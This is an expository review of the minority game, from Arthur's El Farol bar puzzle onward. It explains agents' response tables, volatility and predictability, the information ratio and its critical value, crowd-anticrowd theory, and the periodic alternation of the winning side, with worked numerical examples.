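# The minority game and persistent oscillations in strategy popularity

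## The game and the quantities measured

A minority game is a model in which many agents choose simultaneously between two or more options, and those on the less crowded option win. Drivers choosing between two roads face roughly this problem, as do traders who would rather buy while most others are selling. Agents tend to react to the same recent result, and when enough of them react in the same way, they crowd onto the same option in the next round. The number of agents on an option can therefore swing above and below an even share for as long as play continues.

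### The El Farol bar

The minority game grew out of a puzzle about El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people who decide each week whether to go to the bar. The evening is pleasant only if fewer than 60 turn up. They decide without conferring and know only the attendance in past weeks.

Suppose the last five weeks brought 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35 people. Someone who expects a repeat of last week predicts 35 and goes. Someone who suspects a five-week cycle predicts 76 and stays at home. Both guesses are defensible, but neither can be right if everyone makes it. If all 100 people expect 35, all 100 go. The next week they all expect 100 and stay at home, and the week after that they all expect an empty bar and go. Attendance keeps alternating between 100 and 0, and from the second week on the forecast is always off by 100.

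A better forecasting rule would not help if everyone used it, because a forecast below 60 would send everybody to the bar and a forecast above 60 would keep everybody away. Kets concludes in *The Costs of Miscoordination* that attendance can settle into a stationary state only if people continue to differ from one another.

Arthur tested this by simulation. Each of the 100 agents received a few randomly chosen forecasting rules and acted on the one that had recently been most accurate. Average attendance converged to 60. Persistent cycles disappeared when some agents had rules that detected cycles, because agents who predicted a crowd stayed away.

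The average of 60 probably attracted more attention than it deserved. *Shedding light on El Farol*, by Challet, Marsili and Ottino, showed that agents who draw their rules at random from all possible ones will attend about 60% of the time even without learning. The average also doesn't show how much attendance varies, since a bar with 20 guests one week and 100 the next averages 60 too. The minority game isolates the harder question of how far attendance strays from the capacity.

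### The rules of the basic game

In *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (1997), Challet and Zhang reduced the bar problem to a choice between two symmetric sides, labelled +1 and −1 here. Each of N agents picks a side, and the side with fewer agents wins. N is odd, so there are no ties. After each round the agents learn which side won but not by how much. They remember only the last M winning sides, so they can distinguish 2^M histories.

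An agent chooses a side using a response table, which lists one side for every possible history. With M = 2 there are four histories and therefore 2^4 = 16 possible tables. With M = 3 there are 256 tables, and with M = 5 more than four billion. Before play starts, every agent draws S tables at random and keeps them throughout.

To decide between its tables, an agent keeps a virtual score for each. In the form that Yeung and Zhang (2008), in *Minority Games*, give, a table gains a point whenever its entry matched the winning side and loses a point otherwise, whether or not the agent used it:

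U(t+1) = U(t) − sign[a(t) · A(t)]

U is the score, a(t) is the side the table gave in round t (+1 or −1), and A(t) is the sum of all the agents' actual choices. Because of the minus sign, a table scores when its entry and the sum have opposite signs, which is the minority rule. In the next round the agent follows its highest-scoring table and breaks ties at random.

One round with five agents, M = 2 and S = 2 shows the mechanism. One of the five holds these two tables:

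| Last two winners | Table X | Table Y |
|---|---|---|
| −1, then −1 | plays +1 | plays −1 |
| −1, then +1 | plays −1 | plays +1 |
| +1, then −1 | plays +1 | plays +1 |
| +1, then +1 | plays +1 | plays −1 |

Suppose strategy X has 3 points, strategy Y has 2, and the last two winners were −1 and then +1. The second row applies, and the agent plays −1 because X is ahead. The other four agents split evenly, which puts three agents on −1 and two on +1. The sum A is −1, so side +1 wins and the agent loses. X drops to 2 points and Y rises to 3. The history is now +1, +1, and in the next round the agent follows Y and plays −1 again.

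Y gained its new point for choosing +1, but if the agent had actually followed Y, three agents would have chosen +1 and +1 would have lost. Kets (2007) points out in *The minority game* that agents score their unused tables as if their own move had no effect on the outcome. Every agent makes this mistake in every round, so it may matter even in a crowd of a thousand, where ignoring one agent's move seems harmless.

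The literature uses "strategy" in two senses. Challet and Zhang use it to mean the response table. *Emergence of grouping in multi-resource minority game dynamics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) uses it to mean the resource an agent picks, which is also its meaning in "strategy popularity". Kets avoids the ambiguity by calling the table a "response mode". From here on, this report uses *response table* for the rule and *option* for the thing chosen.

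### Attendance, volatility and two benchmarks

The sum A(t) has the name attendance, a leftover from the bar. It equals the number of agents on +1 minus the number on −1, so the winners number (N − |A|)/2. Because the two sides are symmetric, A averages zero over a long run, and the interest lies in its variance over time:

σ² = ⟨A²⟩ − ⟨A⟩²

where the angle brackets mean an average over rounds. This is the volatility. It also measures waste. In a common version of the game agent i receives a payoff of −a_i·A, where a_i is its choice, and the payoffs of all N agents then add up to −A². As Chakraborti, Challet and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models*, point out, the fluctuations of A therefore measure the losses of the whole population.

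Volatility is usually judged against a population whose agents ignore all history and flip coins. Each choice is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so it has variance 1. The choices are independent, so their variances add, giving σ² = N, or σ²/N = 1. With 1,001 agents, attendance has a standard deviation of about 32, and on average about 488 agents win.

The other benchmark is the most even split an odd number allows, (N − 1)/2 against (N + 1)/2. If the majority changes sides every round, A alternates between +1 and −1, and σ² = 1. Moro's *The Minority Game* gives this as the best outcome, with σ²/N = 1/N. With 1,001 agents, 500 win each round, and the two benchmarks differ by only about a dozen winners per round. Outcomes can be much worse than either benchmark. If all 1,001 agents moved together from side to side, σ² would be N², about a million, and nobody would ever win.

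Some papers count the agents on one side instead of taking the difference between the two sides. Challet and Zhang did so in 1997, so their plots for 1,001 agents fluctuate around half that number rather than around zero. Since the count is (N + A)/2, its variance is a quarter of σ². This is why *Dynamical Mechanisms in Multi-agent Systems* puts the coin-flip level at 0.25 and Moro puts it at 1, though both figures describe the same behaviour.

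### What equilibrium leaves open

A third reference point, from game theory, is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, or of probabilities for choosing, from which no agent can gain by deviating alone. In *Congestion, equilibrium and learning*, Kets and Voorneveld (2007) work out all the equilibria of a single round.

If nobody randomises, the equilibria are exactly the most even splits. Take five agents divided three against two. A loser who crosses over makes the other side the majority and loses there instead, and a winner who crosses over simply joins the crowd. Other equilibria contain agents who randomise. If just one does, the rest must split evenly and the lone randomiser can use any probability it likes. If several do, they must all use the same probability, and each side must hold fewer than (N − 1)/2 fixed agents. In only one equilibrium do all the agents behave alike, and there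 everyone flips a fair coin. (The bar has a counterpart: Chakraborti and colleagues put the equilibrium of a single evening at going with probability 60/100. They add that a careful customer could count the seats but hardly the number of people who might come.)

Five agents have 20 equilibria without randomising, and 101 agents have about 4 × 10^29. These differ only in which agents choose which side, and Kets argues in the 2007 paper that none stands out as the natural choice. Agents who cannot talk beforehand have no way to pick the same one. They could reason their way to the coin-flip equilibrium, since it treats everyone equally. But an agent that outguesses the others earns more than it would in that equilibrium, so in repeated play each agent has a motive to look for patterns in the others' choices. The response tables are a crude model of that search.

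Equilibrium does not fix the volatility either. If t agents always choose one side, t always choose the other, and the remaining N − 2t flip fair coins, the game is in equilibrium for every t from 0 to (N − 1)/2. The volatility is then N − 2t, which can be any odd number from 1 to N. Adding a theory of learning does not settle the matter, since Kets and Voorneveld compared several standard ones and got considerably different predictions. Under one process, in which the more successful choices spread, play ends with at most one agent randomising. Under another, agents reply to recent play and keep their last choice when indifferent, and nobody randomises in the end. If indifferent agents do not keep their last choice, the same kind of process gives no sharp prediction.

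If agents choose independently of each other, with fixed probabilities, the volatility cannot exceed N, because the variance of each choice is at most 1. A volatility well above N means that agents are moving together, and adaptive agents with short memories reach such values.

### Popularity, amplitude and period

With more than two options, a single difference no longer describes how the agents are divided. Huang and colleagues let N agents choose among k options and track each option's popularity n, the number of agents who choose it in a given round. An option wins if its popularity is at or below the fair share, N/k. Above that, it is crowded and loses. For k = 2, this is the basic game, and attendance is twice the difference between one side's popularity and N/2.

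The period of a regular swing in popularity is the number of rounds before the pattern repeats; for the bar with a shared forecast it was two. For a swing between one high and one low value, the mean is their midpoint and the amplitude is half the distance between them. The offset is the distance of the mean from the fair share. It need not be zero, because popularity can rise further above the fair share in crowded rounds than it falls below it in uncrowded ones.

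With 10,000 agents and five options, the fair share is 2,000. An option that alternates between 3,000 and 1,400 agents has a period of 2, a mean of 2,200, an amplitude of 800 and an offset of 200. Huang and colleagues also report a variance, which they measure around the fair share rather than the option's own mean. For a two-round oscillation, this variance equals the amplitude squared plus the offset squared, which is 680,000 here. A large variance can therefore come from a large amplitude, a large offset, or both.

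The coin-flip benchmark also applies here, and *Multiple Choice Minority Game* makes the same comparison for agents choosing among several rooms. If each of the N agents picks one of k options at random, the popularity of each option has variance (N/k)(1 − 1/k). In the example, the variance is 1,600 and the standard deviation is 40 agents, so a swing with an amplitude of 800 is 20 standard deviations, too large to attribute to chance.

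### What a mean-field approximation assumes

Simulating 10,000 agents one by one does little to explain their behavior. A mean-field approximation treats each agent as interacting with an average over the whole population instead of with particular agents. This loses little in the basic game because all agents respond to the same public result, so Moro describes the interaction as already "of the mean field type".

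In the many-option game of Huang and colleagues, by contrast, agents look only at their neighbours in a network and sometimes copy one who has just won. The approximation treats those neighbours as a representative sample of all the agents, so if 30% of the population chooses an option, 30% of each agent's neighbours are assumed to choose it too. The agents' positions in the network then no longer matter, and a short rule gives the next round's expected popularity from this round's.

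Gleeson, Melnik and colleagues (2010), in *Accuracy of Mean-Field Theory for Dynamics on Real-World Networks*, describe the assumptions such a step usually makes. An agent's neighbours must not be linked to each other in ways that make their states dependent. The network must not divide into communities that behave differently. And an agent's own state must be independent of its neighbours' states. This last assumption is a problem for a model of copying, because an agent that has just copied its neighbour holds the same option.

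Real networks routinely break these assumptions, as Ward, Timár and Simon (2025) stress in *Mean-Field Approximation of Dynamics on Networks*, and the size of the resulting error is hard to know in advance. The approximation often works anyway. Gleeson and colleagues compared it with simulations on 21 real networks and found that it did well where agents' neighbours had many neighbours of their own, because one agent then has little influence on the state of any other. It was very accurate for a map of the internet with an average of only four links per node and poor for the US power grid. Huang and colleagues ran their simulations on a square lattice, where every agent has few neighbours. The rule of thumb from Gleeson's comparison suggests that the approximation is less likely to work well there, but that rule comes from epidemics and was not tested on a minority game.

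## What simulations of the basic game show

The basic game has no network, so only three numbers can vary: the population N, the memory length M and the number of tables per agent S. In *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, Savit, Manuca and Riolo gave each agent two tables and simulated populations of 11 to 1,001 agents. For each memory length they ran 32 games, each with newly drawn tables. A game lasted 10,000 rounds, or 100,000 in the largest populations, because the agents need time to learn which of their tables works against everyone else's.

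With 101 agents and a short memory, attendance fluctuated far more than it would if everyone chose by coin flip. It also varied widely between games that differed only in which tables the agents had drawn. The fluctuations shrank as memory grew, dropping below the coin-flip level at M = 5 and reaching their lowest point at M = 6. Longer memories than that left the population worse off, because the fluctuations rose slowly back towards the coin-flip level.

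In *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games*, Manuca, Li and colleagues ran a control in which each agent had only one table and so could not adapt. The volatility then scattered around the coin-flip level at every memory length. Both the excess volatility at short memory and the improvement at M = 6 must therefore come from agents switching between tables.

### One curve for all population sizes

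In larger populations the best memory length is longer, and it grows with the logarithm of N. Savit and colleagues therefore plotted the volatility per agent, σ²/N, against the ratio

α = 2^M/N

which is the number of possible histories divided by the number of agents. The points from all their populations fell on nearly the same curve. This ratio is the information ratio. A population of 101 agents with M = 5 and one of about 400 agents with M = 7 have the same α, about 0.32, and so about the same volatility per agent.

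At small α the volatility per agent is well above 1, the coin-flip level, and is inversely proportional to α. For a fixed memory, σ² is therefore proportional to N². Doubling the number of agents doubles the size of the swings, so they remain the same fraction of the population. Savit and colleagues found this scaling at M = 3. At M = 16, on the far side of the minimum, σ² grew only in proportion to N, as it does for independent agents, so the swings were a smaller fraction of larger populations.

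Manuca and colleagues first estimated the minimum at α ≈ 0.5, which was too high because they had used only whole-number memories. With 101 agents, α jumps from 0.32 at M = 5 to 0.63 at M = 6. They filled the gap by merging some pairs of histories that differed only in their oldest round, so a table could have 11 rows, for example, instead of 8 or 16. Their estimate of the minimum then moved to about 0.35. Near this minimum, some games showed the wide scatter typical of short memories, while others with the same settings showed little. They left open whether the change is a sharp transition or a gradual crossover.

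*Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem* uses methods from the physics of disordered materials to calculate the critical value for an infinitely large population. The result is α_c ≈ S/2 − 0.6626, which is 0.3374 for two tables per agent. Heimel and Coolen (2001) got the same value in *Generating functional analysis of the dynamics of the batch minority game*. They followed the game forward in time instead of solving for its final state, and they let agents update their scores only after many rounds.

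The threshold of 0.3374 is still the reference value for a game in which every agent competes with all the others. Zhu and Meng (2026), in *Hypergraph Minority Game with Local Hyperedge Payoffs*, take it from the earlier calculations and recover it when a single group contains all the agents. Their own model has many small overlapping groups, each with its own minority, and this changes the threshold. For groups of five, with each agent in three groups, their approximate formula gives 0.96.

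Heimel and Coolen showed that below α_c the long-run volatility also depends on the tables' starting scores. If agents start with little or no preference between their tables, the volatility per agent grows without limit as α shrinks. If they start with a strong enough preference, it can shrink towards zero instead. The high volatility on the left side of the usual curve is for agents who start out nearly indifferent.

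### Predictability and the two phases

Savit and colleagues tested whether agents could have predicted the winning side, which volatility does not measure, by counting how often each side won after each history. With 101 agents and M = 4, each side won half the time after every one of the 16 histories. The last four results therefore did not help an agent predict the next one, and no agent won more than half its rounds in the long run. With M = 6, the frequencies were uneven, and some agents won significantly more than half their rounds.

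The usual summary of this unevenness is the predictability H, which Yeung and Zhang define as

H = (1/2^M) Σ_μ ⟨A|μ⟩²

Here μ runs over the possible histories, and ⟨A|μ⟩ is the average attendance in rounds that follow history μ. If M = 1 and attendance averages +4 after one history and −4 after the other, the overall average is zero, but H is 16, and an agent who knows the history can tell which side to avoid. If attendance is instead +41 or −41 equally often after each history, H is zero, although the volatility is 1,681. When all histories are equally common, σ² equals H plus the variance of attendance after a given history, averaged over all histories.

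Physicists distinguish the two phases by H, which is zero below α_c and positive above it. The phase below α_c is called the crowded phase. It is also called the symmetric phase because the two sides are equally likely to win after every history. The phase above α_c is called the dilute or asymmetric phase. Volatility is lowest at α_c.

Savit and colleagues call the crowded phase an efficient market because competition has removed all the information the agents could use. The market is efficient only in this narrow sense. With M = 4, the last five results did carry information about the next winner, but the agents' tables covered only the last four. The population as a whole also does worst in this phase, because the crowds are largest there.

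Calling the volatility curve and the two phases "stylised facts" can mislead, because they are regularities of a model. Economists use the term for regularities in financial returns, such as fat tails (extreme price changes are more common than under a normal distribution) and volatility clustering (turbulent periods bunch together). The basic game does not explain these financial regularities. Its agents have to pick a side every round, whereas traders can stay out of the market. Yeung and Zhang report the financial regularities in the grand-canonical minority game, a variant in which agents may abstain, but only near its critical point.

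In the dilute phase, agents behave more like coin-flippers as α increases, yet H rises. Manuca and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between each agent's two random tables. For any given history, the two tables agree half the time, so about half the agents have no choice of vote. Their fixed votes rarely cancel exactly, and the imbalance favours the same side whenever that history returns. When α is large, the other agents choose between their tables almost at random.

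The fixed votes contribute about N/2 to the volatility and the random ones another N/2, which together give the coin-flip value of N. Only the fixed half is predictable, so on this reasoning H should approach N/2. Manuca and colleagues also compared the actual winning frequencies after each history with those expected if agents picked between their tables at random. With 101 agents, the two differed by a few percent at M = 8 and were nearly identical at M = 11.

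### Why coordination is best at the border

Chakraborti and colleagues explain the position of the border by counting conditions and adjustable quantities. For H to be zero, attendance must average zero after every history, which makes 2^M conditions. An agent with two tables can adjust only how often it uses one instead of the other, so N agents have N adjustable quantities. By this count, they should be able to remove every bias as long as 2^M is no larger than N, which would put the border at α = 1.

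The real border is lower because an agent cannot use a table more than 100% of the time. Many agents, called frozen agents, reach that limit and play the same table in every round. If a fraction φ of the agents is frozen, only (1 − φ)N can still adjust. The border lies where this number equals 2^M, so α_c = 1 − φ. Since α_c is 0.3374, about two thirds of the agents must be frozen at the border.

Above the border, too few agents can adjust to cancel all the biases, so some bias remains. Below it, more agents can adjust than are needed. The surplus agents can swing together from side to side without creating an average bias after any history, and Chakraborti and colleagues attribute the growth of σ² with N² to this freedom. At the border, just enough agents can adjust to cancel the biases, and none are left over to form a herd.

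A special case in which each agent's two tables are exact opposites supports the argument. The tables then contain no fixed votes, no agent needs to freeze, and the border should move up to α = 1, which matches the exact solution.

Most of the possible response tables are near-duplicates of others. Yeung and Zhang describe a smaller set that preserves the main behaviour. It contains 2^M tables, any two of which disagree on exactly half the histories, plus the exact opposite of each, giving 2^(M+1) effectively independent tables. For M = 8 that is 512, compared with about 10^77 in the full set, and simulations with the smaller set produce much the same volatility.

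The N agents together hold SN tables. Many agents hold the same table and move together when SN is much larger than 2^(M+1), but when SN is much smaller, almost no two agents share a table and they act almost independently. With two tables per agent, the ratio 2^(M+1)/(SN) equals α, so at the border the agents hold about three tables for every independent table.

The formula for α_c gives a critical ratio of 0.67 for four tables per agent and 0.78 for six, and the ratio approaches 1 as S grows. The two numbers are therefore comparable at the border, but volatility also depends on how many tables each agent has. Manuca and colleagues found that the dip becomes shallower as agents get more tables, even after they lined up the minima of the curves, so the population coordinates less well when every agent has more options.

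### Crowds and anticrowds

Hart and Johnson, in *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Multi-Agent Minority Games*, calculate how shared tables affect attendance. A crowd is the group of agents currently using a particular table, and its anticrowd is the group using the exact opposite table. These two groups choose opposite sides whatever the history, so their effects on attendance cancel except for the difference in their sizes.

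The derivation starts by writing attendance as a sum over the independent tables, with each table's entry (+1 or −1) multiplied by its number of users. Squaring the sum produces a product for every pair of tables. Averaged over all histories, the product of the entries is zero for two unrelated tables, because they agree as often as they disagree. It is +1 for a table paired with itself and −1 for a table paired with its opposite. What remains is

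σ² = Σ_R ⟨(n_R − n_R̄)²⟩

where n_R is the size of a crowd, n_R̄ is the size of its anticrowd, and the sum runs over the 2^M pairs of opposites. The step that removes the unrelated tables requires all histories to occur about equally often.

Crowd sizes are easiest to estimate in the crowded phase, where the agents' tables are spread fairly evenly over the independent ones. Take 101 agents with M = 2 and S = 2, so that there are eight independent tables. Everyone who holds the highest-scoring table uses it. The only agents who use the lowest-scoring table are those who happened to draw it twice. Hart and Johnson's formula for the expected numbers of users then gives:

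| Pair of opposite tables | Crowd | Anticrowd | Contribution to σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst | 23.7 | 1.6 | 488 |
| Second best and second worst | 20.5 | 4.7 | 249 |
| Third best and third worst | 17.4 | 7.9 | 90 |
| The middle two | 14.2 | 11.0 | 10 |

The total volatility is 837, or 8.3 per agent, compared with 1 per agent for coin flips. More than half comes from the agents using the best table, because almost no agents use the opposite one. For longer memories, the sum is about N²/(3 × 2^M), so the volatility per agent is about 1/(3α). This matches the finding by Savit and colleagues that volatility is inversely proportional to α on the left side of the curve.

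As memory grows, there are more possible tables, and fewer agents hold the best one. More agents hold two poor tables, and by using the better of the two they unintentionally join an anticrowd, which cancels part of the crowd. An agent with six tables is less likely to hold only poor ones, which explains the shallower dip. At very long memories, almost every table has at most one user, and its opposite has none. There is then nothing to cancel, and each of the N agents contributes 1 to the variance, as a coin-flipper would.

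Hart and Johnson tested the general formula by recording how many agents used each table over 1,000 rounds in each of 16 games. The volatility they calculated from these counts closely matched the volatility they measured directly. This is good evidence that crowds and anticrowds account for the fluctuations, but weaker evidence for any particular prediction of crowd sizes, because the calculation used crowd sizes taken from the simulation.

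### Does it matter whether the history is true?

The crowd-anticrowd formula does not depend on the order in which histories occur, or on whether they really happened. Cavagna tested this in *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game* by replacing the record of past winners with a random string of M results, drawn anew each round and shown to all the agents. The agents looked up the string in their tables as if it were real, but still scored the tables against the side that actually won. With 101 agents and averages over 100 samples, the volatility curve, including its minimum, was the same as with real histories.

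However, the invented history had to be the same for everyone. When Cavagna gave each agent a different one, coordination disappeared and the results matched coin-flipping at every memory length. He concluded that the agents need shared information, but that it doesn't have to be true. On this view, M matters only because it sets the number of rows in a strategy's table.

Later simulations narrowed that conclusion to the crowded phase. In *Relevance of memory in Minority Games*, Challet and Marsili used M = 8 and 200 samples and found no difference between true and random histories in that phase. In the dilute phase, true histories gave lower volatility and predictability than random ones. The winning side is biased there, so some histories come up more often than others. The agents in effect face fewer than 2^M histories, which is like playing at a smaller α.

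Ho, Man and colleagues, in *Memory Is Relevant In The Symmetric Phase Of The Minority Game*, then found a difference deep inside the crowded phase as well. They simulated up to 3,232 agents, averaged over 1,000 runs, and measured 15,000 rounds in each run after the game had settled. Below α of about 0.2, true histories gave consistently higher volatility than random ones, and the gap widened as the population grew. With 101 agents, the number Cavagna had used, they reproduced the earlier agreement. They believe the variation between runs hides the gap in such a small population. Hung and Liaw, in *Effective memory of the minority game*, also report substantial differences in the crowded phase.

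Cavagna's result therefore holds as an approximation. A random shared signal reproduces the shape of the curve, and Ho and colleagues saw no effect of true history on volatility for α between about 0.2 and the border. Their results also show that, with true histories, the single curve of Savit and colleagues separates into different curves for different population sizes when α is below about 0.1, because the volatility per agent at a given α still depends on N.

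Ho and colleagues attribute the difference between true and random histories to how the tables' scores change. In the crowded phase, each true history tends to come up twice in every 2^(M+1) rounds, with a different winner each time. A table that gains a point on one occasion loses it on the other, so the scores regularly return to a tie. This keeps agents close to indifferent between their tables and therefore ready to switch together. Random histories do not follow this pattern, so the scores of an agent's two tables can drift apart, and an agent with a clear favourite keeps using it instead of switching with the crowd.

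## Why the winning side alternates in the basic game

The large swings of the crowded phase come from a cycle that runs separately for each history. If agents remember two rounds, for example, one history is a win for −1 followed by a win for +1. When this history first comes up, no table has yet gained or lost a point for its entry in that row. The agents split about evenly, and one side, say +1, wins by a small chance margin. Every table with +1 in that row then gains a point, and every table with −1 there loses one.

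Manuca and colleagues explain the next step with an agent whose two tables differ only in this row. Until the history returns, both tables give the same answers and score the same points, so the one with +1 in this row stays ahead. When the history returns, the agent follows that table. All the other agents in the same position do the same, so +1 becomes crowded and side −1 wins. The tables with +1 in this row lose the point they had gained and the scores are level again, so the third occurrence of the history is like the first.

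Agents split almost evenly between the two sides on odd-numbered occurrences of a history. On even-numbered occurrences, they crowd onto the side that won the last time that history occurred. In a run with 101 agents and M = 2, attendance swung widely in bursts separated by quieter stretches.

### The size of the crowd

With two random tables per agent, a quarter of the agents hold two tables that say +1 after the history in question. Another quarter hold two that say −1, and half hold one of each. Suppose all scores are level apart from the points from the last occurrence. At an odd occurrence the half with a choice flip coins, which leaves about N/2 agents on each side. At the even occurrence that follows, the whole half chooses +1. The split is then 3/4 to 1/4, and attendance is

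A ≈ 3N/4 − N/4 = N/2

With 1,001 agents, about 751 choose one side and 250 the other. Attendance, the difference between the two sides, is about 500, and its square is about 250,000. If the agents flipped coins, the average square would be 1,001. Because this attendance is a fixed share of the population N, its square grows as N² instead of N. Savit and colleagues found this scaling in the crowded phase.

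Agents who can switch win less often. An agent whose two tables agree wins one of every two occurrences, while an agent whose tables disagree wins about half of the odd occurrences and none of the even ones, or about a quarter overall. This fits the simulated earnings reported by Manuca and colleagues, who found that in the crowded phase agents did better the more similar their two tables were, and that it made no difference how much they differed from the other agents.

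The crowd is larger when each agent has more tables, because more agents then have at least one table that gives +1. *Phenomenology of Minority Games in Efficient Regime* (Wawrzyniak and Wislicki, 2009) gives the largest attendance for N agents with S tables each as N(1 − 1/2^(S−1)), which is 3N/4 for three tables. If every agent held every possible table, all N agents would join the same side at each even occurrence and nobody would win.

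The assumption that all other scores are level usually fails, because other histories are also halfway through their cycles. One of an agent's tables may then be ahead for reasons unrelated to the current row. If u histories, including the current one, have had an odd occurrence but not yet the even one, the same kind of count gives an expected attendance of N/2 for u = 1, 3N/8 for u = 2 and 5N/16 for u = 3. For large u it is close to N/√(πu). Longer memories leave more histories halfway through their cycles at any moment, which weakens the crowd.

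With M = 1 there are only four tables, so Wawrzyniak and Wislicki could list all twelve combinations of history and scores that the game can reach. Expected attendance is zero in half of all rounds, ±3N/8 in a quarter, and ±N/2 in the remaining quarter. For 401 agents these values are 0, about ±150 and about ±200, and simulated attendance clustered around all five.

### The full cycle of 2·2^M rounds

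If all 2^M histories come up equally often, each recurs about once every 2^M rounds. The strategy scores associated with a history level out after it occurs twice, so the whole game should return to a similar state after 2·2^M rounds.

Jefferies, Hart and Johnson, in *Deterministic Dynamics in the Minority Game*, derive the same number as the shortest possible cycle. The game repeats only when the history and all the scores return to their earlier values. The points from a given history cancel for every table only if that history comes up again with the opposite winner. Different winners lead to different next histories, which must meet the same condition, so the cycle has to include every history. The shortest cycle passes through each one exactly twice. It is an Eulerian trail, a route that uses every link of a network once.

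For M = 2, the cycle lasts eight rounds. In *Statistical properties of the attendance time series in the minority game*, Zheng and Wang found that two eight-round sequences of winning sides dominated their simulations. The table follows one of these sequences from a point where all scores are equal, using the crowd sizes from the count above.

| Round | Last two winners | Occurrence | Agents on +1 | Winner |
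|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1, −1 | odd | about 50% | +1 |
| 2 | −1, +1 | odd | about 50% | +1 |
| 3 | +1, +1 | odd | about 50% | +1 |
| 4 | +1, +1 | even | 66% | −1 |
| 5 | +1, −1 | odd | about 50% | +1 |
| 6 | −1, +1 | even | 66% | −1 |
| 7 | +1, −1 | even | 69% | −1 |
| 8 | −1, −1 | even | 75% | −1 |

The crowds grow towards the end because fewer histories remain unfinished. For 101 agents, the crowds contribute about 750 to the volatility, and random scatter adds a little under 100. The total is close to the 837 that Hart and Johnson get by counting crowds and anticrowds.

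An agent with a memory of two rounds cannot exploit this cycle, because each sequence of two winners is followed once by each side. An agent with a memory of three could predict every round, because each sequence of three winners appears only once in the cycle. This is why Savit and colleagues found information about the next winner in the last M + 1 results but none in the last M.

The cycle also complicates the statement that predictability is zero in the crowded phase. Wawrzyniak and Wiślicki (2011), in *Mesoscopic approach to minority games in herd regime*, point out that the two sides can win equally often after a history and still follow a pattern, such as strict alternation. They also found that H, which uses average attendance, depends strongly on the scoring rule in this phase, while a version that uses only the winning side does not. The table suggests that this is because each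 side wins equally often after every history, but all the large crowds are on +1, so average attendance is not zero. If strategies gained or lost points in proportion to A, average attendance would have to be close to zero, because one large crowd would then outweigh several small ones in the scores.

### How regular the cycle is

Zheng and Wang simulated 1,001 agents with two tables each and averaged over 32 runs. They compared the number of agents on one side with the number on the same side some rounds later. For M = 2, the most common result after eight rounds was no change, while after one or five rounds the changes clustered around several values. The chance of no change peaked at every multiple of eight rounds for M = 2 and at every multiple of 16 for M = 3.

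These peaks are statistical, and the game does not repeat exactly. For M = 1, the calculation by Wawrzyniak and Wislicki gives a chance of only 7/16 that the expected attendance is the same four rounds later, although no other interval gives a higher chance. The irregularity comes from ties between tables, which agents break at random. Their picks can change the winning side and therefore the next history, so the order of the histories can change from one cycle to the next.

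Researchers disagree about how much the ties matter. Jefferies and colleagues treat them as a small disturbance to a deterministic game. In their simulations with 101 agents and memories of two to four rounds, random tie-breaking changed the winner in about 6% to 9% of rounds. Wawrzyniak and Wiślicki hold that no calculation can describe the real dynamics without the random steps. The two views are largely compatible. The equal odds in the calculation for M = 1 apply before the agents have drawn their tables. Once they have, the agents without a choice lean slightly towards one side after each history, and that side tends to win at odd occurrences. Consistent with this, Manuca and colleagues found that the winners at two successive odd occurrences differed less than half the time. The lean keeps the order of histories fairly stable, but an occasional win by the other side is enough to prevent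 exact repetition.

In *The Full Strategy Minority Game*, Acosta, Caridi and colleagues (2011) prove that the winning side alternates with probability 1 in a game that contains exactly one copy of every possible agent. They treat an ordinary game as a random sample from this one, which lets them calculate the probability that the ordinary game breaks the pattern for the first time.

The number of tables per agent affects the two patterns differently. In simulations by Manuca and colleagues, the alternation after each history stayed nearly certain throughout the crowded phase with 16 tables per agent, but Zheng and Wang report that the full cycle becomes less obvious as the number of tables grows. This is likely because few agents lack a choice when they have many tables, so the lean is weaker and chance decides more of the odd occurrences.

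Ho and colleagues separated the two patterns more directly by showing the agents random histories. With 1,616 agents and M = 5, the alternation after each history remained, but the full cycle disappeared. The alternation requires only that a history recur, while the full cycle also requires each winning side to become part of the next history.

Scoring in proportion to attendance removes most ties. Tie-breaking then changed the winner in only 0.7% to 3.4% of rounds in the simulations by Jefferies and colleagues. The exact cycle still became much longer and differed from run to run, because it repeats only when the scores return to earlier values, and those values were now sums of many different attendances. Attendance still peaked regularly at about N/2. Wawrzyniak and Wislicki trace the peaks to a split of the tables into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group. When a particular history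 comes up, all the high-scoring tables prescribe the same side, and the three quarters of agents who hold at least one of them choose it. Those tables then lose so many points that the two groups swap places. Agents who had two high-scoring tables now have two low-scoring ones and vice versa, and for the other half of agents, who have one of each, the better table becomes the worse.

### A mean-field estimate of the volatility

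Manuca and colleagues expressed the alternation as a formula by treating the histories as independent. At any moment, a given history has level scores with probability 1/2, an outstanding point in favour of +1 with probability 1/4, and an outstanding point in favour of −1 with probability 1/4. A table's total score is the sum of these contributions over all 2^M histories, so when 2^M is large, the scores follow roughly a normal distribution.

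An agent uses the best of its S tables. A table with a high score is somewhat more likely than average to contain the entry that won last time, and this tendency determines the size of the crowd at an even occurrence. In terms of attendance, the result is

σ² ≈ N + (4N²/(3·2^M)) · χ²(S)

where χ(S) is the average of the largest of S random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is zero for one table, in agreement with the control runs in which agents could not adapt, and about 0.56 for two. The volatility per agent is then about 1 + 0.42/α, which has the same inverse dependence on α as the simulations.

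The formula holds only when α is small. Even then, Ho and colleagues found that its scaling fits only games with random histories. The derivation ignores how each true history restricts which one can come next.

### More than two options

In *Multichoice Minority Game*, by Chow and Chau, agents use response tables to choose among k options. Only the option with the fewest agents wins, as long as somebody chose it. This rule is stricter than the fair-share rule of Huang and colleagues.

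Chau, Chow and colleagues, in *Multiple Choice Minority Game With Different Publicly Known Histories*, explain the resulting pattern by the same overcrowding. Take three options X, Y and Z, two tables per agent, and scores that are level apart from those for one history:

| Occurrence | On X | On Y | On Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | X, by chance |
| Second | 5/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | Y, by chance |
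| Third | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | Z |

After X wins, the 5/9 of agents with at least one table naming X all choose X. Once Y has also won, tables naming X or Y are tied, ahead of those naming Z. Only agents with two tables naming Z then choose Z, so Z wins. Each option has now won once, so the scores are level again.

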